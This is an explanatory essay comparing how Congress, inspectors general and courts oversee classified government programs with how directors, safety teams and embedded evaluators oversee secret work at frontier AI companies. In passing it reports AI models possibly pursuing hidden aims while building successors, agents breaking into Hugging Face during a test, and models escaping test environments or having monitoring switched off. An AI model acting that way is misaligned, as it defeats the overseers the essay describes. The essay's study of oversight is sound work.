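# How oversight inside private AI companies differs from oversight of government secrets

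## How are government secrets overseen, and who does that work inside an AI company?

Governments let a few people outside a secret program's chain of command see its secrets in order to check it. In the United States, these cleared overseers are mostly members of Congress and their staff, inspectors general, and government auditors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now keep much of their work secret too, including models that nobody outside the company can use. Company directors, safety staff and a few invited outsiders are responsible for overseeing that work. How much of a cleared overseer's job they can do depends on the powers they have.

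### How the government keeps a secret

Classification is an official's formal decision that releasing information would harm national security. President Obama's 2009 executive order still sets the three levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the conditions. The official must be able to describe the damage and must set a date for declassification. Nobody may classify a document to hide a violation of law or to spare an agency embarrassment, and the director of an office in the National Archives can order the release of information that an agency classified against the rules. Officials do not always follow these rules,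 and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. A company needs no such reason to keep a training method or an unreleased model secret, and it does not have to set a date for disclosing it.

A person must meet three requirements to read classified information. An agency must find them eligible, normally after a background check, and this finding is called a clearance. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also need the specific information for an authorized government task, which is called "need-to-know." A clearance alone is therefore not enough, and the executive branch decides who needs to know.

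Compartments restrict access further. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. Most intelligence compartments are within Top Secret rather than a fourth level above it, so someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate admission to open the files on human sources. Officials may create a compartment when they find the threat to particular information "exceptional", as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). Some compartments are unacknowledged, meaning only the people admitted to them know they exist. Even at the National Archives office that oversees classification, only the director and one other employee may be admitted, and only the director for the most sensitive programs.

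This creates a problem for overseers, who can hardly ask about a program they haven't heard of. Congress addressed it in the intelligence authorization act for 2022. The head of an intelligence agency must notify Congress before setting up a new program of this kind, and must report when each existing one began, why, what it costs a year and what it is doing now. Briefings follow at least twice a year. The committees may still misjudge a program, but they should at least know it exists.

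### Who watches the secret programs

Before 1975, hardly anyone oversaw government secrets. Subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Many people thought the subcommittees were too close to the agencies to be objective. In *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service lists "benign neglect" among the descriptions of this oversight.

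This ended after Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* in December 1974 that the CIA had been spying on anti-war activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigating committee, which Senator Frank Church of Idaho came to lead. The investigation lasted 16 months and involved up to 150 staff at a time, some 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Church and his vice-chairman first secured a pledge of cooperation from President Ford. Documents sometimes came late, but the staff read internal files that had never been public. The committee held most of its hearings behind closed doors. It exposed the FBI's long campaign to disrupt and discredit political groups, whose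 targets included Martin Luther King Jr., and two National Security Agency programs that monitored communications into and out of the country. In its final report, the committee mainly blamed a failure to apply the checks that the Constitution already provided.

The inquiry led to two permanent committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and its House counterpart in 1977. A law passed for fiscal year 1981 requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and to report illegal activities and significant failures. According to Kaiser's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2010), the committees have exclusive legislative authority over only the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, and share authority over the rest with committees on defense, justice, foreign affairs and spending.

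The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes a system in which some members and staff see more than others. House members swear an oath of secrecy. Senators do not, though their cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements. A House member may have at most two cleared personal aides, and those aides may not see compartmented information, so committee staff do the expert reading. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, instead of the full committees.

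An inspector general is an official within an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and the legislature. After the Iran-Contra scandal, Congress created the CIA's first independent inspector general in 1989, a post the president fills with the Senate's consent. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, looks for waste and mismanagement across the government, but its authority to examine intelligence agencies has been contested. When Kaiser wrote in 2010, a proposal to clarify its authority to audit the CIA had not yet been adopted.

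Secret programs need standing overseers more than ordinary ones do. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms", a distinction Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984. In police patrols, legislators inspect a sample of what an agency does. With fire alarms, they rely on citizens, interest groups and the press to complain, and then respond. Congress learned of deadly waiting times at veterans' hospitals in 2014 largely through such complaints. Secrecy prevents most of them, because the people who might complain do not know what is going on. Oversight of secret programs therefore has to rely more on patrols and on insiders who are willing to report what they see.

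The congressional intelligence committees have a mixed record. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional", and critics still complain of overlapping jurisdictions and limited expertise. The committees also tell the public less about what they find than their formal rules suggest. Either committee may vote to disclose classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. As of early 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, the House appeared to have used its disclosure procedure once, and the president agreed to declassify the document before any floor vote. The Senate committee negotiated with the Obama administration over redactions to its study of CIA detention and interrogation.

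### Their nearest equivalents in an AI company

The most important secret at a frontier AI developer is often a working model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that built it. Companies have a strong reason to do this, since a model that can do AI research is very valuable to its owner and would be just as valuable to a rival. Stix and colleagues worry in particular that a model could covertly pursue its own aims while helping to build its successors, and that a company could gather great power before anyone outside notices. In April 2025, they found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about the practice.

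Testing a model just before its public release misses this period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. This happened long before there was a finished model to give to an outside tester. Apollo performs such evaluations itself and has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

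Four groups stand roughly where the government's overseers stand.

- Directors have formal authority over the company and can usually replace its chief executive. They come nearest to a congressional committee, though they owe duties to the company and work largely from what management brings them.
- A board safety committee, where one exists, is a smaller group of directors who take up safety questions in more depth. It resembles the intelligence committees in being a specialized part of a larger body with many other concerns.
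- An internal safety team tests models and reviews plans from day to day. Its members sit close to the work, as an inspector general does, but they are employees and answer to the management whose decisions they question.
- Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company with access to internal systems, under an agreement with it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had such a team at Anthropic since October 2026, and OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations the following month.

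Security restrictions limit what all four can see, and some of the reasons for them are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional reader is also another person a spy or competitor might approach. So companies confine evaluators to agreed subjects and controlled workspaces. Apollo is sending a team of six into OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), judged OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

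Access to information can narrow even without a policy restricting it. In a fast-moving company with a thousand or more employees, information doesn't spread well unless someone works to share it, and a safety team may have to ask each group what it is doing. Automation could make this worse. If models come to do most of the research, a very small group could run an important project without the safety team ever hearing of it. The project would in effect be an unacknowledged compartment, but without the statute that requires the government to list its compartments for Congress.

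Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to powerful internal models, possibly with security clearances, so that fewer people can misuse or steal them. But this would also leave fewer people in a position to object. They also propose an internal oversight board and a technical team to supervise deployment, presumably because restricting access without assigning anyone to oversee the models would repeat the pre-1975 arrangement.

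### The case for the comparison

The Senate intelligence committee turned fifty in May 2026. Over those five decades, American agencies have kept running programs that are secret from the public while some people outside the agencies read about them. Congress receives reports even on compartments whose existence is secret, so a company that says its work is too sensitive for any outsider has to explain why its secrets need more protection than those. The Church Committee's staff started from nothing and were handling the intelligence agencies' internal files within about a year.

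The companies have accepted much of the government's reasoning. Anthropic also holds that the public cannot see everything, so a few qualified people should look and report back. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In intelligence policy, an article in Just Security likens the congressional committees to a corporate board and the intelligence agencies to the company's management. It uses the comparison to urge the committees to step back from detail, and quotes with approval the view that a board need not "see every scrap of paper that the management team sees".

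Access alone also explains too little about the fifty years of oversight. Before 1975, the armed services subcommittees were responsible for overseeing the CIA, but they stopped none of the abuses that the Church Committee later documented. Their successors had better information and also had ways to make an agency care about their opinion of it.

### Five supports and three questions

Five supports hold up the government's overseers, at least on paper:

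- control of money, since an agency may spend only what Congress grants it;
- compelled access, chiefly through the subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify;
- penalties for lying to the overseer;
- protection from dismissal, for overseers and for the staff who bring them problems;
- independent selection, so that the people under scrutiny do not pick their own examiner.

A private company might provide the same oversight by other means, such as a contract clause or a provision in its charter (the founding documents that set out who elects directors and what they must pursue). Any arrangement that provides this oversight counts as a substitute. Three questions help distinguish a working substitute from oversight allowed as a courtesy: who holds the power, whether the overseen party can revoke it, and what happens after a refusal.

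Congress has a statutory right to reports on compartments, and no agency can repeal a statute. But that right is less secure than it looks, because presidents have long claimed that the Constitution gives them control of secrets. When Congress required 30 days' notice of new special access programs, the military's equivalent of intelligence compartments, President Trump wrote in 2017 that he expected to give it in most cases "as a matter of comity", and reserved the right not to. If an agency refuses to provide a report, the committee can raise the matter when the agency next needs money.

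METR's position at Anthropic is different because it holds its access by agreement with the company. On the second question, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) wrote bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the team arrived, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors, because they work for a regulator. The third question has already been tested on a small scale. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had seen that evidence and used its right to tell readers about the removals, but it had no budget to withhold.

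## Can an overseer cut off an AI company's money?

A congressional committee that objects to a secret program can try to stop its funding. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through appropriations made by law, and intelligence agencies are not exempt. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a request of $81.9 billion for national intelligence, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists another $50.0 billion for military intelligence. The public learns little beyond these totals, so Congress has to legislate on amounts it cannot print in the law.

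### How Congress funds a program it cannot name

Congress funds the intelligence agencies in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (2013). First, the intelligence committees write an authorization act, which permits an activity and sets how much an agency may spend on it. Then an appropriations act supplies the money. For most intelligence spending, the defense subcommittees of the appropriations committees write this second act. The intelligence committees know the programs better. In 2013 each intelligence committee had about 40 staff, while each defense subcommittee had 15 to 20 for the whole military budget.

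The secret figures go into a classified annex that accompanies the public act. The annex contains a schedule of authorizations, which lists the amounts, and pages of explanation and instructions. The public act for fiscal 2026 incorporates the schedule, which therefore "has the status of law", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, insisted in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists that only the schedule, not the rest of the annex, has the force of law.

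Under a separate statute, section 3094 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" it. As the statute defines it, this normally means that the agency named the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and that Congress both authorized and appropriated the money. The two main exceptions let the CIA draw on a contingency reserve and let an agency move money to a more urgent, higher-priority activity, but both require notice to Congress. If Congress has denied funds for an activity, the agency may not use other money for it.

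The Antideficiency Act of 1870 backs this up with personal penalties, at least on paper, for officials who keep a defunded program running. It forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money. The Government Accountability Office's guide *Antideficiency Act* lists suspension and removal among the sanctions. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. The head of the agency must also report every violation to the president and Congress immediately.

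### The end of Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, started a program called Total Information Awareness to search credit card, medical, travel and police records for signs of terrorism. It later renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. The research had $137.5 million in fiscal 2003, and the Pentagon wanted $169.2 million for the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

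Congress refused to fund the program. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains a clause barring it from receiving funds under "this or any other Act". The ban also covers any successor program and any other federal department that might fund one, so renaming or moving the program would not restore its funding. House and Senate negotiators told the Pentagon to close the responsible office immediately and listed the four research projects that DARPA could keep.

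The same clause exempted a set of analysis tools described in the classified annex. Agencies could deploy these only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-U.S. citizens. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in the National Journal's *TIA Lives On* that key projects had moved to a group working mainly for the National Security Agency. They had new names but the same funding, often under the same contracts. One of them, Genoa II, had become "Topsail", according to Salon's summary of the story (2006).

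I think people who take this as proof that the cutoff failed are reading too much into the record, since Congress itself had paid for the tools in the annex.

It closed the office, ended the program's public form and restricted what the remaining tools could do to Americans. Only cleared readers could check whether every renamed project fitted the exception. The public also lost sight of the research, as the Computing Research Association's *TIA Fades to Black* (2004) had complained two years before Harris's article.

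### A power that Congress often neglects

The Congressional Research Service's oversight manual ranks appropriations among the most effective tools Congress has. Congress has often used this power carelessly. Between December 2004 and October 2010, it enacted no intelligence authorization act. Each year it instead put a clause of about 60 words into a defense spending act, declaring that all the intelligence money in the act counted as specifically authorized. This satisfied section 3094, but it replaced bills and reports that normally run to hundreds of pages. Several members blamed the practice for waste. One very expensive surveillance system went ahead without the support of either intelligence committee before the government canceled it.

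The 9/11 Commission thought that splitting authorization and appropriation between committees was part of the problem. One of its proposals was to let each intelligence committee do both, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2010 that Congress had not adopted it.

Enforcement is weaker still when the president is behind the violation. No one has ever received a criminal penalty under the Antideficiency Act, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). During the 2025 government shutdown, the Pentagon paid troops from research and procurement accounts. The administration said this was legal, and any prosecution would have to come from the Justice Department, which answers to the president. GAO can identify a violation but cannot punish it. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that Congress's usual remedy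 is to withhold money, which does not work against an administration willing to spend without an appropriation.

The Antideficiency Act works better at lower levels. In *The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150*, Candreva (2019) examined 207 violation reports from fiscal years 2006 to 2017. Most of the violations were small relative to agency budgets, and employees seemed comfortable reporting their own mistakes. Candreva concluded that the act stops agencies from overspending and from buying things Congress has not authorized. Yet apparently nobody was disciplined for the two most prominent violations, a 2014 prisoner exchange with the Taliban and billions of dollars in payments to health insurers.

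The objection that Congress uses its power over funding badly is largely right, so a company's arrangements have a lower standard to meet. But even a negligent Congress receives a budget request every year, and an agency that wants money for a secret activity has to describe the activity to someone outside the agency.

### Iran-Contra and money from elsewhere

The most famous attempt to escape this control began with a war in Nicaragua, where President Reagan had secretly authorized the CIA to support the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government. In 1982 Representative Edward Boland, chair of the House intelligence committee, won a ban on spending for the purpose of overthrowing that government. The CIA then mined Nicaraguan ports, and Congress found out from the *Wall Street Journal*. In October 1984 a second Boland Amendment barred the intelligence agencies from directly or indirectly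 supporting military operations in Nicaragua. The Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) describes what the White House did next.

A presidential advisory board decided that the staff of the National Security Council did not count as an intelligence agency, so the ban did not apply to them. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Oliver North, a member of his staff, then asked foreign governments and private donors for money. A retired general, Richard Secord, ran the supply operation through a network of companies that became known as "the Enterprise". Later the Enterprise also sold American missiles to Iran and passed some of the profit to the Contras. That diversion gave the scandal its name, but by Van Cleve's account it provided about 10% of the Contras' financing during the cutoff, while foreign countries provided about 90%.

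A file in the Reagan Library gives the legal argument of the administration's defenders that the amendments restricted what agencies spent, and that no law stopped private citizens from giving to the Contras. The congressional investigators accepted part of this argument. They held that a president could urge other countries to give money directly, but that once officials controlled the money, it was public money and needed an appropriation.

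Officials must deposit any money they receive for the government in the Treasury, a rule that *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026), a law review article, traces to an 1849 statute. Justice Department lawyers once applied the rule to an undercover FBI agent's winnings in an illegal card game. In 1991 Congress closed part of the gap in its control of intelligence spending. Agencies may now spend money that Congress did not appropriate only on activities they report to Congress under agreed procedures, and a covert action needs a formal presidential finding whatever the source of its funds.

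From the start, an AI company has the kind of independent funding that the Enterprise eventually obtained. Customers and investors legally pay for its work, and no legislature votes on the amount. North's group had to hide its accounts, and its operation collapsed after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986. A company that funds a secret model from its own revenue doesn't have to hide that funding, and no equivalent of the 1849 statute requires it to hand its income to an overseer before spending it.

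### Who could refuse an AI company money?

The company's directors oversee it and can reject a budget, but their interest in safety depends on the company's charter and on who they are. A normal corporate budget gives them only imprecise control over individual projects, because managers can move staff and computing power between projects after the board approves the total.

A board could pass a resolution modeled on section 3094. It could require the board's specific approval for any training run above a certain size, require managers to give notice when they shift computing power to another project, and forbid them to use any on a project the board had refused. Rationing computing power would work better than rationing cash, because training a large model requires computing power and machines can log its use. The weakness of this approach is that the board could repeal the resolution.

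Investors have leverage over companies that spend more than they earn. In 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Congress attaches conditions to grants in a similar way, and SoftBank's condition concerned the investors' stake in the company. An investor could also ask for a safety condition, but investors are not overseers, and a developer with several eager backers can take money from one that asks for less.

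Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could stop a developer's work faster than anyone else. They sometimes cut off a customer on principle. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But a supplier has a strong reason to keep serving a frontier developer that provides much of its expected revenue. Microsoft told its shareholders in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or roughly $280 billion.

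The government is also a customer, and in 2026 it used its purchasing power against a developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It then demanded freedom to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth's move threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors, and the company sued.

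The company could afford to refuse because the contract was small compared with its revenue and investment. That same month, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion and that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been 1.4% of revenue, and the new investment was 150 times as large. When Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, by contrast, it withheld the program's entire budget. The supply-chain label was a more serious threat than the lost contract because it also affected other customers.

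The Pentagon was also pressing for fewer restrictions. A government could instead make safety a condition of its purchases, but the officials who sign the contracts have their own mission, and this episode shows that their aims can differ greatly from an overseer's.

### Who pays the overseers?

An overseer with no power over a company's money may still do good work if its own funding is secure. Inspectors general have some protection. The president's budget must separately list the amount each inspector general requested, so Congress can see if the administration proposes less, and the inspector general may add a comment if the lower amount would seriously hamper the office. The CIA's inspector general has a separate account within the intelligence budget. Such protection has limits. During the 2025 shutdown, GAO closed for lack of an appropriation when it should have been examining the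 Pentagon's spending.

Outside evaluators mostly have much smaller budgets. METR relies on donations. It accepts free use of developers' models but does not take payment from them for its evaluations. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools large gifts from philanthropists. At its February 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much in less than half a day. But the donors do not work for Anthropic, so its managers cannot cut the grant after a critical report.

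Safety teams inside a company have no such distance, and OpenAI's best-known promise to one of them went badly. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. But OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get in any given year, and because the 20% was based on mid-2023 computing power, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more.

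Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. An agency that diverted money from a purpose Congress had fixed by law would have had to answer to Congress. OpenAI's managers had made the promise themselves, and no law required them to tell anyone that they had not kept it.

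## Can an overseer force an AI company to reveal what it knows?

OpenAI's managers could stay silent about their broken promise on computing power, but an intelligence agency must report to Congress without being asked. A congressional committee can also issue a subpoena. It relies heavily on the agency's reports to do so, because a subpoena has to describe the information the committee wants.

### The duty to keep Congress informed

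Section 3091 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". This duty covers significant activities that an agency is still planning, so the committees can object beforehand, though they have no veto. The next section puts the same duty on agency heads, who must also hand over any material on intelligence activities that either committee requests. They may hold back some detail out of "due regard" for protecting their most sensitive sources and methods, but they may not withhold information merely because it is classified.

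The rules are looser for covert action, which tries to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally reports it to both committees before it starts, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may tell only the Gang of Eight. Since 2010 the other committee members have had a right to know that such a notice exists and to get a general description of it, and the president must reconsider the restriction within 180 days. The president may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

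Presidents have interpreted these exceptions broadly. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding authorizing arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them, and Justice Department lawyers then advised that the president had almost complete discretion over what counted as timely notice. When only a few people are notified, they can also be unable to do much with the information. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance but could not consult his staff or a lawyer about it. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program, and put a copy of the letter in a safe.

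Sometimes the agency doesn't report. In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, learned that since 2001 the agency had been planning to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and that it had never told the committees. He canceled the program and briefed the committees the next day. The statute sets no penalty for failing to report. A committee can respond through the budget or by holding up a nominee, but only after it finds out. Still, the duty to report gave Panetta a clear reason to tell Congress at once about a program his predecessors had concealed.

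### From a request to a courtroom

Most congressional inquiries begin with a letter asking for documents or a briefing, and the recipient may legally ignore the letter. If negotiation fails, the committee can issue a subpoena. Many House committees let the chair do this alone, while Senate committees more often need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Members of the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas by themselves.

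If the recipient still refuses, the committee can vote to hold that person in contempt and send the matter to the full chamber. From there Congress has three ways to enforce its demand.

- It can refer the case to a federal prosecutor under a law that dates from 1857. Refusal is a misdemeanor with a sentence of up to a year in jail.
- It can ask a judge to order compliance. Disobeying the judge then risks a further contempt finding by the court.
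- It can send its own sergeant-at-arms to detain the person, which neither chamber has done since the mid-1930s.

All three work badly against the executive branch. Presidents claim a right, called executive privilege, to keep some internal deliberations confidential. The Justice Department, which employs federal prosecutors, has maintained since 1984 that it need not prosecute an official who withholds information under such a claim. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a failed gun-trafficking investigation, and the Justice Department, which he led, declined to prosecute him. The House sued that August, and the parties settled in 2019, four years after Holder had left office.

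Judges tend to press Congress and the executive branch to compromise, and the delay favors whoever holds the documents. House subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified behind closed doors in June 2021, when a different president was in office. A statute lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but not against officials who refuse on grounds of governmental privilege.

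A private company is in a much weaker position. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-ad website Backpage, for documents on how the company screened ads for signs of sex trafficking. Ferrer refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in court. A judge ordered him to comply that August, and the company handed over a large volume of internal records. This took ten months, which is slow by the standards of AI development but far quicker than Holder's case.

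### What an inspector general can see

An inspector general does not normally need a subpoena to read the agency's files, because the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to all agency records that relate to their work. Some agencies argued that "all" had exceptions. The FBI withheld grand jury and wiretap material from the Justice Department's inspector general, and in 2015 the department's lawyers partly sided with the FBI. Congress overruled them the next year with a law stating that access covers all such records unless a later statute expressly excludes them.

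Inspectors general use subpoenas to get information from outsiders, such as a contractor that won't produce its accounts. Most can subpoena only documents, though the Pentagon's can also compel testimony from people outside the government. The CIA's inspector general has direct access to all of the agency's employees and contractors, and the CIA's director may dismiss an employee who won't cooperate.

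The CIA statute also lets the director forbid the inspector general to begin or finish an investigation, or to issue a subpoena, if this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". The director must then send the congressional intelligence committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments. The secretary of defense has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general, with 30 days to explain. This power is a large exception to an inspector general's independence, but using it requires telling Congress that the inquiry exists.

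### The fight over the CIA detention study

The dispute over the Senate's study of CIA detention and interrogation tested nearly all of these powers. It began in December 2007, when the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations without properly reporting it. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee then read the cables describing the same sessions and found that the treatment was much harsher than the agency had led them to believe. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

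The committee would normally have read the documents in its own secure offices. Panetta proposed instead that staff work in a building the CIA leased in Virginia, on computers the CIA supplied, with a separate drive that the agency would not enter. The committee agreed. CIA contractors read every document before the staff could see it. The staff received more than six million pages over several years. The White House held back about 9,400 other documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege. It never formally claimed the privilege, and the committee never got the documents.

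In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already read were disappearing. The CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages from the system in two batches. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, the agency first denied this, then blamed its contractors, then blamed the White House, and finally apologized. By then the staff had found drafts of an internal CIA review, ordered by Panetta, which Feinstein said agreed with some of their most serious findings. The review became important in 2013, when the CIA officially disputed those findings. Staff members took a printed portion of it to a safe in the Senate.

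CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff had obtained it. John Brennan, by then the director, told the committee's leaders about the search in January 2014, and the agency's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to investigate the Senate staff for a possible crime. Feinstein raised the matter on the Senate floor in March. In July the CIA's own inspector general, David Buckley, found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to, and that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline for the five.

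The committee still finished a study of some 6,700 pages and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. So a determined committee with cleared staff could establish what a secret program had done, even though the agency resisted. The work took more than five years, and much of the trouble arose because the agency controlled the building and computers. Embedded evaluators also tend to read sensitive material on the company's systems, but they can't complain on the Senate floor, and they have no inspector general to investigate if the company searches their files.

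### What a company cannot refuse

An AI company has neither executive privilege nor the power to classify information. It may hold classified material if it works for the government, but those secrets belong to the government. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that Congress may compel private people to give it information it needs to legislate. The case concerned Mally Daugherty, an Ohio bank president and the brother of a former attorney general, who had ignored a Senate subpoena. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, and individuals may refuse to incriminate themselves, though corporations have no such right.

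A company can cite trade secrecy to decline a journalist's request or to limit what an invited evaluator publishes, because neither can compel an answer. When the company is subpoenaed, trade secrecy usually affects how whoever receives the information handles it rather than whether the company must supply it. Judges can restrict who reads a confidential document, and a committee can agree to keep it private. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural gas reserves, which the company had called trade secrets. The court presumed that Congress would treat the estimates responsibly.

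Committees have already used this power on OpenAI. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Sam Altman for information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In May 2026 Comer (2026), who chairs the House oversight committee, asked Altman for documents and a briefing on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. He reminded Altman that the committee may investigate "any matter" at "any time". Regulators can also compel answers. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors to answer questions about their partnerships.

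Congress can probably extract a specific document from an AI company more easily than from the White House, but it first has to know what to ask for. No committee receives regular reports on unreleased models, training runs or safety failures inside the companies. Jordan and Comer were following up on matters that were already public. A company could run a dangerous internal project for a year without refusing any lawful demand, because no overseer would know enough to make one.

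### What directors, safety staff and evaluators can demand

Within the company, directors have the strongest right to inspect records. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If management refuses, the director can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for a quick order, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware judges have called the right "essentially unfettered", but it has exceptions for directors whose interests have become openly opposed to the company's, and the court may attach conditions. Shareholders have a much narrower right, which Delaware cut back further in 2025, mostly to formal records such as board minutes.

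A single director can demand information from the company without winning a vote, which is an advantage over a congressional subpoena. But as with a subpoena, the director must know to look. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Nothing had stopped the directors from asking beforehand whether the company was about to launch a chatbot, but apparently they hadn't thought to ask.

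Delaware law goes some way toward a duty to inform by making directors responsible for setting up a system for reporting bad news to them. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from the manufacturer Blue Bell killed three people. Managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule that required managers to report such results. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors for failing to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risk. An AI company's directors would be wise to assume that decision applies to them. But the standard is easy for directors to meet, and courts apply it after the harm has occurred.

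A board could set a stricter reporting rule itself, requiring managers to tell it within a few days, without being asked, about any new internal model above a certain capability, any escape from a test environment and any time someone switched off monitoring. Inside the company, this would be a fair substitute for section 3091, as long as the board wanted to know and did not repeal the rule.

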